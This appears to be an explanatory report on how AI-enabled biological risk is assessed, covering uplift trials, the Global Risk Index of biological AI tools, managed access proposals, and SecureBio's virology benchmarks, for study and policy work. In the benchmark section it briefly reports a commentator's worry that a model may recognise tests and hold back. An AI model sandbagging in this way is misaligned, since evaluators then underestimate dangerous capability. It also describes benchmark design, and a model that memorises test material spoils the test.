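# Risk assessment tools for AI-enabled biological threats: what they measure and where they fall short

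## What does an assessment of AI-enabled biological risk measure?

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that a person or group uses an artificial intelligence system to help cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) places the problem under biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. Biosafety, by contrast, concerns accidents in legitimate research. AI developers, governments and research institutes now use tests, trials and rating schemes to judge how large the risk is. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access rules.

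The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, stresses in its explainer *AI and Biorisk* that even non-experts can cause biological harm without AI tools. An assessment therefore has to separate what AI adds from what was already possible without it. It also has to account for the fact that most of the relevant abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that helps a student work out why an experiment failed can do the same for someone with bad intentions.

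### Uplift and the comparison group

The central concept is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model adds little if it produces an alarming passage that a search engine would have turned up in a minute. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. They argue that to measure uplift, an assessor must also specify who the user is, what information that user has without the model, which task is at issue, how experts will score it, and how large an effect must be to count.

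Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group of participants who attempt the same task without the AI system, usually with internet access only. Researchers should assign participants to the groups at random. If participants chose for themselves, those who opted for AI might be more motivated or more skilled, and researchers would mistake the effect of those advantages for uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials, which estimate how access to a model changes what people do, from benchmarks, which score a model's outputs on a fixed set of questions.

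A comparison group without AI help is becoming harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, points out that search engines now build AI into their results, so participants with "internet only" may be getting AI help anyway. AI-assisted search arguably belongs in the baseline when a trial is meant to measure what one new model adds to everything already available, but it hides part of what AI as a whole has added.

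Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI institute uses it only for studies of harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage is close to the UK institute's but lacks a methodological definition, and OpenAI has used the term for changes from one model version to the next. Uplift figures from different organisations may therefore not be comparable.

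Even with an agreed definition, the same result can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. Suppose that 10% of participants in a hypothetical trial succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it. As a difference, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or one more success for every ten people who receive the system. As a ratio, it is 2, meaning that AI doubles the success rate. A reader given only the ratio can't tell how rare success was without AI, and a reader given only the difference can't tell how many times more likely the system made a person to succeed.

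The percentages also don't show how many people took part. With 20 people in each group, they would mean two successes against four, a gap that could easily arise by chance. By the standard approximate test for two proportions, each group would need about 100 people for this gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if AI had no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would require slightly more than 200 people in each group. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore does not show that there is none.

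### Which system, which threat, which user

"AI" here covers two kinds of system. Language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are general-purpose systems that work in text. They can gather scattered information, explain it, and help plan or troubleshoot an experiment. Biological AI tools are specialised systems trained on biological data, for example to predict a protein's structure or design a new protein. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Hooker and colleagues analyse the two under separate threat models. The model for language models concerns access to information and planning, while the one for biological tools concerns the creation of novel biological artefacts.

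The boundary between language models and specialist biological tools is becoming less clear. Chan and colleagues describe agentic systems in which a language model breaks a research goal into steps and operates specialist software to carry them out. Testing the language model and the specialist tool separately could miss what they can do together.

A related distinction is between known and novel threats. Helping someone reproduce an existing agent mostly involves information and skill, and an assessor can at least describe what success would look like. A novel agent has no such reference point. Matthew Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, doubted that AI could produce designs that conventional engineering could not reach with enough rounds of trial and error. On that view, an assessment should measure how many rounds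 AI saves. The evidence has since changed. Researchers have used AI to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and Chan and colleagues report in a review that 16 of them proved viable in the laboratory. They found no published case of an AI-designed novel human pathogen that had been validated by experiment, and they caution that a novel sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

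Testing this question directly would itself be hazardous. Walsh argues that nobody should create agents that a model predicts to be highly pathogenic just to check the prediction. That seems clearly correct, and it means assessments of novel threats have to rely on harmless stand-ins and expert judgement.

An assessment must also specify who is using the AI. Much of the public discussion concerns novices, people with little or no laboratory training in biology, but even that category needs defining. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a field such as microbiology and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree, so their results apply neither to complete beginners nor to specialists. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more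 precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. State programmes and similarly resourced groups may gain least relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more for them because they have the staff and laboratories to use it. A trial with novices cannot show how much AI helps any of these other groups.

### Capability, uplift and risk

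Discussions of AI-enabled biological risk often conflate what a model can do, what a user can do with it when its safeguards are in place, and how likely harm is.

Capability is a property of the model. Testers measure it by trying to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, and often use a version without safeguards so that refusals do not hide its abilities. A high score shows that the knowledge or skill is present in the model, but not that a person could use it. The user still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and, for most purposes, do hands-on work.

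That last requirement matters a great deal in biology. In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Batalis divides the route to biological harm into a planning and design phase and a physical execution phase. The US Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* that someone must physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has practical value. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "real uplift risk", at the laboratory bench, from uplift in knowledge.

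Safeguards also affect what a user can do with a model. A capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may give a malicious user very little help. If participants in a trial use a version without safeguards, the trial estimates what people could do if the safeguards failed, rather than what they could do with the product customers receive. Estimates with and without safeguards are both useful. Safeguards can fail, and the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no control over whether they stay in place.

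Risk also depends on how often people would attempt harm, how often they would succeed and how bad the consequences would be. Walsh formally defines each scenario *i* by a description *S*, a probability *P* and a consequence *C*, and calculates the size of its risk as *P* × *C*. Each scenario without AI has a parallel one with AI. AI raises the risk if it increases either the probability or the consequence and the other does not fall enough to offset the increase.

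Each scenario in this scheme consists of several steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose that the task in the invented trial is one such step, that the steps are independent, and that the remaining steps together succeed once in a thousand attempts. The whole plan then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts without AI and twice in 10,000 with it. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 0.01. How much this matters depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success would do, neither of which a trial measures. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly argues that decision-makers need further qualitative and quantitative analysis before they can tell whether a capability result is cause for concern.

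### The families of tool

Assessors use several methods, which measure different things. Ratings grade specialised biological AI tools by how much their functions could assist misuse and how easily people can obtain them. The Global Risk Index, for example, covers 57 tools. Benchmarks test a model on its own. A knowledge benchmark consists of questions with known answers, often with an expert baseline (the score of human specialists on the same test), while an agentic benchmark requires the model to complete a multi-step task using software tools. Both ratings and benchmarks mainly provide evidence about capability.

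Human trials measure uplift, either on written tasks or in a laboratory. In expert exercises, specialists probe a model for dangerous assistance or judge the plans that others produce with it. Gupta and colleagues think that exercises without a comparison group are good at discovering that a failure is possible, but not at establishing how much a population of users would gain.

Risk models combine such results with assumptions about actors, steps and consequences to estimate how likely harm is. Capability thresholds are decision rules rather than measurements. A developer defines in advance the level of ability that will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published frameworks that tie release to risk thresholds.

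### Older frameworks and the turn to AI

Methods for assessing dual-use biology are older than the concern about AI. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, described a "dual use" dilemma in which the same technologies can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. Known as the Fink report, it proposed that seven types of "experiments of concern" should need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions, according to the National Research Council's summary. The committees would assess each proposed experiment and could reject it.

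The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), written at the request of the US Department of Defense, assesses capabilities rather than experiments. Its framework has four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what skill and resources an actor would need, and how far defensive measures could mitigate the harm. Experts weigh these qualitatively to rate how concerning each capability is relative to the others. The committee presented its own assessment as a snapshot in time.

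Language models entered the discussion in 2023, when a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that chatbots could give non-scientists dual-use information. The exercise had no comparison group, as Gupta and colleagues observe, so it could not show uplift. That October, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), whose concerns included models that substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition depended on capability. The order also called for studies of how AI could increase biological risk.

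President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Two months later the National Academies released *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study for the Defense Department that readers can use with the 2018 framework. An order signed in June 2026 covers models based on their cyber capabilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

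The 2023 order did not settle how to compare biological risk with and without AI, and in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, CSET asked what framework experts would use. The first version of Walsh's paper, from January 2024, offered the pairs of scenarios described above as what it called a "simplistic framework", then explained why this gave a biorisk manager nothing to act on. Chatbots make online information easier to find, so it is reasonable to conclude that they raise the probability of success at the planning stage, but nobody knew by how much. A manager who learns only that a risk has gone up cannot tell whether the increase is meaningful or whether the technology's benefits justify it.

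Better measurement resolves only part of this complaint, because someone still has to decide which outcomes matter and how much added risk is acceptable. At the end of 2024, Batalis still found no comprehensive understanding of which outcomes should count as concerning. As a fallback, Walsh suggested updating the 2018 framework by having experts judge how AI tools affect each of its four factors. That would help a manager decide where to direct attention, but Walsh concedes that it would not necessarily show whether overall risk had changed.

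## How are specialised biological AI tools rated?

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools applies expert judgement, of the kind Walsh proposed, to individual tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. It grades tools that predict or design biological molecules and organisms, or that help plan experiments, by how much they could assist someone intent on harm. The grades are based on scientific literature and expert opinion, not on direct tests of the tools.

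### How the Global Risk Index works

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides its method into six steps. The team first defined eight categories of tool by function, including protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment automation. It then found 1,131 tools in those categories, from 76 countries, and selected 57, developed in 24 countries, to represent the state of the art.

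In the fourth step, the team surveyed when and where the tools came out, their potential for change, and which stages they could assist between an idea and a usable weapon. The team then scored each tool on misuse-relevant capability, meaning how far its functions could help with a harmful task, and on maturity and availability, meaning how well developed it is and how easily someone could obtain it. They combined these into a composite score and used it to place each tool in one of three bands: "recommended action", "consider action" or "no immediate action required".

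RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates the 57 tools by colour. It rates 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that they warrant case-by-case follow-up. It recommends no immediate action for the other 29, about half. The colours indicate priority for further work and don't measure the probability of an attack. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose which tools deserve a deeper assessment.

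A single colour also doesn't show the reasons for a rating. Suppose, for illustration, that assessors scored capability and availability from 1 to 5, then multiplied or added the two scores. A very capable tool that its developer shares with only a few partners (5 and 1) would tie with a feeble one that anyone can download (1 and 5). Yet the restricted tool needs protection against theft, while the feeble one probably needs no action. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the composite for deciding what to do.

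The best-known figure from the Index, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential (8 of 13) were fully open source. Availability counts towards the rating, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red, and the figure cannot show whether developers tend to release the most dangerous tools openly. Testing that would require comparing the capability scores alone of open and closed tools. The figure still matters because a developer cannot recall a tool once people have downloaded it. The same report cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards.

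The 23% figure for high-concern tools covers only the 57 tools the team scored, which it had selected as state of the art. Those 57 are about 5% of the tools it found. The other 1,074 have no rating, and most are presumably less capable.

### Why rate tools instead of testing them?

Developers of language models rely heavily on direct tests, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends judging biological tools without running them. Smith, Rose and colleagues explain why in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. Language models all take text and return text, so one set of questions can test many of them. Biological tools differ in their inputs, architectures and outputs, so a test written for a protein design tool would be useless for one that assembles genomes from sequencing data, and each would need testers with a different technical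 background.

Knowing which tools to test is also hard. With language models, an assessor can start with the few companies that build the largest ones. But state-of-the-art biological tools come from a broad range of academic and commercial groups, and some need little computing power to train. Smith and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, about 33 times as much.

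More recent tools show the same problem. Rivera's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, compares AlphaFold 3 with RFdiffusion, a model that designs entirely new proteins. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train and would have fallen under the order. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10²⁰, about 645 times less, and would not have, although Rivera considers the ability to design new proteins potentially more hazardous than structure prediction. Small models can also outperform large ones. On ProteinGym, a public set of benchmarks for predicting the effects of mutations, a model with a handful of parameters ranked tenth of 72, ahead of some much larger protein language models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats it as an open question how well computing power tracks the capability and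 risk of these tools. Sorting them by training compute could therefore lead a regulator to miss some of the most important ones.

Smith and colleagues add that tests can themselves be dangerous. A realistic test may involve completing a task that a weapons developer would also have to complete, so whoever writes the test creates information that could spread or be stolen. Walsh's objection to making dangerous agents in order to check a prediction therefore extends to tests run entirely on a computer.

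The Centre recommends that assessors first review many kinds of tool using literature and expert opinion. If they identify a high-risk group but lack enough information for a decision, specialists could test tools in that group directly. Their findings could then inform automated tests for later tools. At each stage, the assessor should ask whether a test would add enough to justify its cost and the hazard it creates.

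This seems a sensible order of work, but the practical part of the argument weakens as ratings accumulate. Designing tests for more than a thousand dissimilar tools is impractical, but designing them for just the 13 red ones is a much smaller job. The hazard of testing does not shrink in the same way, because the tools that most need testing are also those whose tests would be most sensitive.

### What can go wrong with a rating

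A tool's rating depends on how the assessor thinks harm would come about, and experts do not agree on this. Smith and colleagues concede that nobody knows which step in developing a biological weapon is the greatest bottleneck, and therefore which kind of tool is most worrying. Rivera also finds little shared understanding of the threats that biological tools pose. The Centre treats a broad assessment as a way to learn which tools matter, whereas Rivera wants government agencies to work out detailed threat models first, then use these to identify the capabilities of concern and ways to detect them.

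Without such agreement, two careful schemes can give quite different impressions of the same kind of tool. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that protein engineering has more tools in need of immediate action than any other category in the Index. Chan and colleagues, who grade types of capability by misuse potential, accessibility and possible consequences, place protein design in a moderate tier, but add that it becomes a leading concern when the user can also have the designs made. Both results can be right, because a large category will tend to contain more tools in need of immediate action even if most of its tools are harmless. But policymakers who read only one of the two might set different priorities depending on which they read.

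If several assessors rated the same tools independently and published how often they agreed, readers could see how much a tool's colour depends on who scored it. High agreement would not prove the scores right, since experts can share a mistaken view of the threat.

Assessors who work from the literature also depend on what developers publish. Rivera reports that when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not had access to it. The researchers argued that this had prevented an objective evaluation. An assessor who has only the paper faces the same problem. Drug companies and other commercial developers may publish nothing about their best tools.

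The resulting error could go in either direction. Researchers have reason to report the tasks on which their tool did well, so an assessor may overestimate its reliability. But few legitimate scientists will have tried the harmful uses that concern the assessor, let alone published the results, so the literature may also understate what a tool can do. The dispute over whether to run direct tests matters because they would help with both problems.

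Ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the team did its research. By December 2026, 15 months had passed since publication, nearly enough time for a new set of leading tools to appear if developers kept up the same pace. A rating can also stop applying to the tool it describes, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) can train it further on new data, which may give it abilities the original lacked.

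RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep the ratings current. RAND plans to add automated web searches for new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field would do a preliminary screening based on the tools' technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones it prioritised. The Observatory is also meant to identify sectors and regions that need closer scrutiny and give governments early warning of new capabilities.

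Developers would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans into a calculator, which would estimate the risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate. The calculator could still be useful because developers know things about their models that no paper contains, and they can act on a warning before release. However, it relies on honest answers, and developers who are eager to publish have a motive to understate the risk.

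Automation should make the ratings more current, but it does little to reduce their dependence on published descriptions, which the language model would read. If the model screens out a dangerous tool because its description is bland, the experts may never see it. RAND could estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of the tools the model screened out.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the ratings, because the Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution. A public list of red tools would help people looking for something to misuse. When Manlangit and colleagues tried to build on the Index at a hackathon in April 2026, they had to assemble a substitute for the missing list from public databases kept by the research group Epoch AI. They found 361 protein engineering models and could assign 103 of them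 to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom. They acknowledge that their substitute leaves out several influential models, some because the databases classify them as general-purpose and at least one because it is not in the databases at all.

Manlangit and colleagues then withheld their own sensitive data for the same reason, so the next group would face the same difficulty. The Observatory will not entirely solve this either, because RAND plans to publish only summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. Without an outside check, readers have to take the colour ratings largely on trust. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent reviewers see the names and scores in confidence and publish their verdict on the method.

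### Scoring particular uses and listing capabilities

RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) presents a method for assessing one kind of use, modifying selected viral capabilities with AI, rather than a whole tool. It is much narrower than the Index, which covers eight categories of tool.

The Index scores tools without considering who uses them, although the same tool may help a specialist far more than a novice. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, think that a thorough assessment needs expertise in how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck, and what different adversaries want and can do. They recognise that many developers have no access to this expertise. Adding a score for the user's skill would bring a rating closer to the actual risk, but would require information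 that is harder to obtain.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) lists the capabilities that would make any biological model a concern. Unlike an index of tools, such a list does not go out of date each time someone releases a new model, and it can be published without pointing readers to a particular download. The Fink report took a similar approach to laboratory research, naming types of experiment that should need review.

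A list of capabilities needs to be paired with a method for assessing which tools have them, though. Rivera makes a similar point about *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the National Academies' 2025 study, which gives examples of capabilities to watch for. Rivera thinks capability is a much better guide to risk than computing power, but only if evaluators can detect it reliably. The Index is thus better seen as a complement to a list of capabilities, since it records a judgement about which tools have them.

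### From a rating to a decision about access

Carter and Butchello's proposal for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes how a rating could determine who may use a tool. They developed it through interviews with developers, funders and other experts, followed by a workshop in September 2025. The proposal sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes two kinds of access. Users with the full model have its code, training data and weights, and can run or alter it without supervision. An application programming interface (API) instead lets users send requests to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

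| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

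Above level 1, API access relaxes the requirement by one step. The checks become stricter as the level rises. For level 2, a developer might confirm a user's email address and institutional affiliation. Level 3 adds a stricter identity check and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also look at project plans, for example by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague at the same institution.

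To assign a level, Carter and Butchello start from the Global Risk Index's scoring guide and its eight categories. They then consider whether the developers trained or validated the model with new experimental data, whether it can produce designs unlike anything previously documented, and whether it works across a wide range of organisms. Their example of level 1 is a model that predicts whether proteins will interact. A broad model trained on sequences from many forms of life, but without experimental validation, is at level 2. Level 4 is for models that are directly relevant to dangerous pathogens and have new laboratory data supporting their predictions. Carter and Butchello say that best practices for assigning risk levels do not yet exist, and they expect developers to adapt and revise the guidance.

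Rivera, writing a few months earlier, argued that managed access was premature for existing tools. Many are built by academic groups, which rarely have the money or staff to run servers and vet users and are not well placed to judge who is trustworthy. An API can also hinder legitimate science, because researchers often want to retrain a model for a particular task or connect it to other software. Rivera thought that without clear threat models and reliable evaluation methods, the harm to research would probably exceed the gain in security.

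Some developers even question whether a design is a hazard at all. Rivera reports that at a workshop in January 2025, several members of the protein design community argued that a design becomes dangerous only when someone physically makes it, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory screening. Rivera accepts that this is true now but expects better tools to reduce the screening needed, and thinks it is more effective to identify a threat at the design stage than after someone has built it. That is a good reason to prepare access controls early, even for someone who doubts that current tools need them.

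The two positions are close on several practical points. Carter and Butchello would leave the least risky tools entirely open, expect relatively few to reach levels 3 and 4, and want funders to provide cheap or free hosting. They also point out that some APIs let users retrain a model without seeing its weights. Rivera recommends that US national laboratories build infrastructure for tiered access in case future tools need it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many current tools belong in the upper levels, which cannot yet be settled from the ratings.

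Legitimacy checks can also be unfair, because they tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to judge applications. An API can widen access, because researchers without powerful computers or programming skills can use a hosted model but may be unable to run a downloaded one. The same convenience would help a malicious user who got past the checks, so the case for APIs depends on developers monitoring how people use them.

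In RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that no existing mechanism links safeguards to specific advances in the technology. They propose an "if-then" framework that defines thresholds for hazardous capabilities and the policy responses that follow if a tool crosses them. The framework also includes steps that policymakers can take in advance.

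Deciding on a response in advance saves time. If governments start debating what to do only after a dangerous tool has appeared, people may already have downloaded it. Agreeing on the conditions early also makes it harder to change them later to suit a particular developer. But an if-then rule depends on assessors being able to tell when its condition has been met. If they have to infer a tool's abilities from a paper, they may recognise that it has crossed a threshold only after its release, which for an open tool would be too late for many of the possible responses.

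Neither a red rating nor a high risk level currently obliges anyone to act. Manlangit and colleagues examined 18 policy instruments relevant to protein engineering tools, 14 from the United States and 4 from the United Kingdom. They found none with an enforceable requirement that applies to an AI-generated protein design before someone tries to make the protein. Their review was quick and qualitative, and it is not a legal opinion. Voluntary adoption may also be harder than for language models. GovAI notes that a handful of companies build the leading language models, while a fairly large number of research groups in many jurisdictions build biological tools, which makes self-regulation less likely to succeed.

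### When a language model operates the tool

The ratings above treat each biological tool as a separate object with its own level of risk, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. Many advanced tools require expertise in both biology and computing, because the user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, often write some code, and interpret technical output. This has been a barrier even where the tool is free to download.

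The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that language models may substantially lower this barrier. They can explain a tool, help troubleshoot it and, when working as agents, operate some tools themselves. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment, an early agentic benchmark (see the next section), in which agents could already perform initial tasks of selecting and operating several biological tools. The Forum expects agents to run whole projects with many advanced tools in the near future.

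The Forum distinguishes two effects of AI agents. They may let less skilled people use existing capabilities, which requires no advance in biology. They may also help experts do things that were previously impractical, by coordinating several tools and repeatedly refining designs. In either case, an agent and a tool together could be riskier than separate evaluations would suggest. Zakaria, from the Index, likewise warns that a tool's technical complexity does not make it safe and that the risk changes fundamentally once the tool is connected to a general-purpose AI system.

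A tool can therefore become more dangerous after it is rated without changing itself. An open tool that only a few hundred specialists could use when assessors rated it might become usable by many more people after a better agent is released. A score for the user's skill would have the same problem, because software may now supply part of that skill. The Forum also expects that non-experts may in some cases use agents to assemble new tools for narrow tasks. The Index and the Observatory could miss such tools, which might never appear in a paper or a public database.

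A few of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that offering a tool through an API with basic user checks could make automated agents less likely to reach it. This can work only for tools that a developer hosts, not for those already in circulation.

The Forum therefore recommends evaluating agents and biological tools in combination. This seems right, but the workload grows quickly. Pairing the Index's 57 tools with each of five language models gives 285 combinations. If each agent can use any two tools together, there are 7,980, and each new language model adds another 1,596. Assessors will have to choose a small number of combinations to test, and ratings of individual tools, though flawed, are one of the few guides for choosing them.

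## What do tests of a model on its own show?

Testers can compare language models by giving them the same set of questions, known as a benchmark. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scores about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores don't show that the model knows nearly three times as much virology as a virologist, partly because of how the test awards marks.

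### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The VCT has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. Some require tacit knowledge, and some require interpreting an image. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would not directly show that a model could help with the most dangerous work.

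According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), PhD-level virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

This rule makes blind guessing almost useless, because a question with four statements has 15 possible selections and one with ten has 1,023. It also makes a difference in knowledge look larger than it would if each statement were marked separately. Suppose every question has five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get all five right on about 22% of questions, which is close to the real expert baseline. A model that judges slightly more than 90% of statements correctly would score about 61%. The gap between them is about 17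 percentage points on statements and 39 on whole questions.

Strict marking is defensible because one mistaken belief can ruin an experiment. But a baseline of 21.6% does not mean that virologists know only a fifth of their subject, and the ratio of the two scores has no simple interpretation.

### Results on SecureBio's other benchmarks

SecureBio runs three further knowledge benchmarks. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer these questions in free text, and graders check each answer against a list of points it must or must not contain.

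The table shows SecureBio's results for four successive OpenAI models. Some of the figures come from OpenAI's summaries of SecureBio's work, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model tested (2026) | VCT | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April) | 52% | 65% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, best configurations (July) | 54% | 68% | 60% | 68% |
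| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 58% | 66% | not given | 62% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | about 61% | modestly above GPT-6 Astra | below GPT-6 Astra | below GPT-6 Astra |

VCT scores have risen steadily while WCB scores have fallen since July, so the apparent trend depends on which test one follows. SecureBio describes the latest results as mixed changes rather than a distinct step up in biological capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's own tests similarly. He sees a slight fall on tests of help for novices and small progress on more advanced tests, though he worries that the model may recognise tests and hold back.

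Small differences in score deserve little weight. The three-point gain on the VCT between the last two models amounts to about ten questions. SecureBio runs each test at least ten times, which reduces the effect of luck, but scores still depend on the exact model version and settings. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on WCB, but OpenAI later gave SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.5 as 59.7%. That gap, for nominally the same model, is about twice the latest gain on the VCT.

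### What the expert baseline represents

The 61% score is so far above the expert baseline that such variation hardly matters, but it is less clear whom the baseline represents. OpenAI, citing SecureBio's preprint, reports that 36 virology experts took the VCT and averaged 22.1%, half a point above the baseline in SecureBio's December report. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. OpenAI considers scores above that level noteworthy.

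GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore all 36 experts who had taken the VCT. That is a small sample of the world's virologists, and SecureBio says that experts often answer only a subset of a benchmark's questions. In the most extreme case, the one expert who outscored GPT-5.5 on WCB had answered just two questions. Someone who on average gets half of such questions right has a one-in-four chance of getting both right and the same chance of getting both wrong. An individual expert's average is much less reliable than that of a model that answers the whole test many times, so the highest and lowest expert scores partly reflect luck.

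Expert baselines also depend on the statistic used. The VCT baseline averages the scores of individuals working through a test, but a virologist with a failed experiment can ask a colleague. For a separate test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI scores the experts' most common answer to each question, which yields a baseline of 80%. This is closer to asking a team, and it will usually be higher than the average member's score. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so the 36.4% baseline depends on the two or three best performers.

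A model can also outscore every expert on one test and score below some experts on another that seems to cover similar skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 58% on the VCT, higher than GPT-5.5, which had already outscored every expert. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, in which the model must explain how to correct a faulty version of a commonly published laboratory procedure. The 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 54%.

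The format may explain part of this. OpenAI made the test by turning 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, and producing a correct answer is usually harder than recognising one. But TroubleshootingBench also requires short written answers, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48% on it, well above the bar for that test. "Better than experts" therefore applies to a particular test and a particular group of people, and doesn't establish how well the model would do in a laboratory.

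### Shortcuts, leaks and saturation

A high score on a multiple-choice test might not reflect any knowledge of biology, because the wording can give answers away. For example, if true statements tend to be longer or more carefully qualified, a model that has learned this pattern can pick them out without understanding the experiment in the question.

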